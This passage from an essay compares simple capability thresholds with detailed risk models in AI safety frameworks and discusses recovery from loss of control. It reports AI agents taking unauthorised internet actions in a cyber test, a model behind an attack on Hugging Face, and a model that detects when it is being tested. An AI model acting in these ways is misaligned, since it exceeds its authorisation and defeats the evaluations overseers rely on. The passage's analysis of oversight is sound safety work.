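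DeepMind's levels for AI research come closest to targeting a common cause, because the company treats this ability as a risk factor for misuse, misalignment and wider social harms. But a model reaches the first of the two levels only when it has already sped up AI progress substantially. By then people may have less time to prepare for everything else, so the earlier alert threshold matters more for AI research than for most other risks.

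Recovery requires the least knowledge of how the trouble will start. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece from October 2026, proposes a standard for military systems under which the people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions in the time available. The standard applies whether or not the AI meant to disobey. In one of the article's examples, agents in a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. That same month, OpenAI took nine days to finish containing the model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

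But staff who ignore alarms will start the recovery late, and no recovery plan can undo the theft of a model or the release of a virus. It therefore makes sense to block the known routes to irreversible harm first, and to rely more on recovery where the harm is reversible and the list of routes is probably incomplete.

### The case for simple thresholds

A simple threshold is still much easier to enforce than a full model of every route to catastrophe. If a company has promised to add a safeguard when an AI model reaches a certain score, an inspector needs to check only the score and the safeguard. Checking a risk model with hundreds of estimates could take months, and people can reasonably disagree about nearly all of them.

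A company under commercial pressure can exploit that disagreement. If its risk estimate multiplies five factors, lowering each by 30 per cent cuts the estimate by 83 per cent, even though no single change looks outrageous. The company could also ask for another round of modelling whenever the result suggested that an expensive safeguard was needed.

DeepMind's framework already leaves room for judgement. The company may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards. That can be true of each release, but two companies could each use the other's weak safeguards to justify not improving their own. Thezvi argues that broad assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail if its leaders only want to look responsible. He finds the major developers' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will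 commit to anything.

Simple thresholds also have problems. A company can stop just short of one, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much better than earlier models at detecting when it is being tested. Some of DeepMind's levels also require judgement, such as deciding whether AI progress has accelerated "substantially". An outsider can enforce a threshold only if the company has fixed the test and the pass mark in advance.

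A developer can use a detailed model to choose its thresholds and still apply them with a simple rule. A threshold also does not have to measure a capability. For example, a company could promise not to give its agents wider access until staff have stopped every running copy within an hour in an unannounced drill. An inspector could check this by timing the drill, which would be useful whether the danger came from a scheming model, a software fault or an engineer's mistake.
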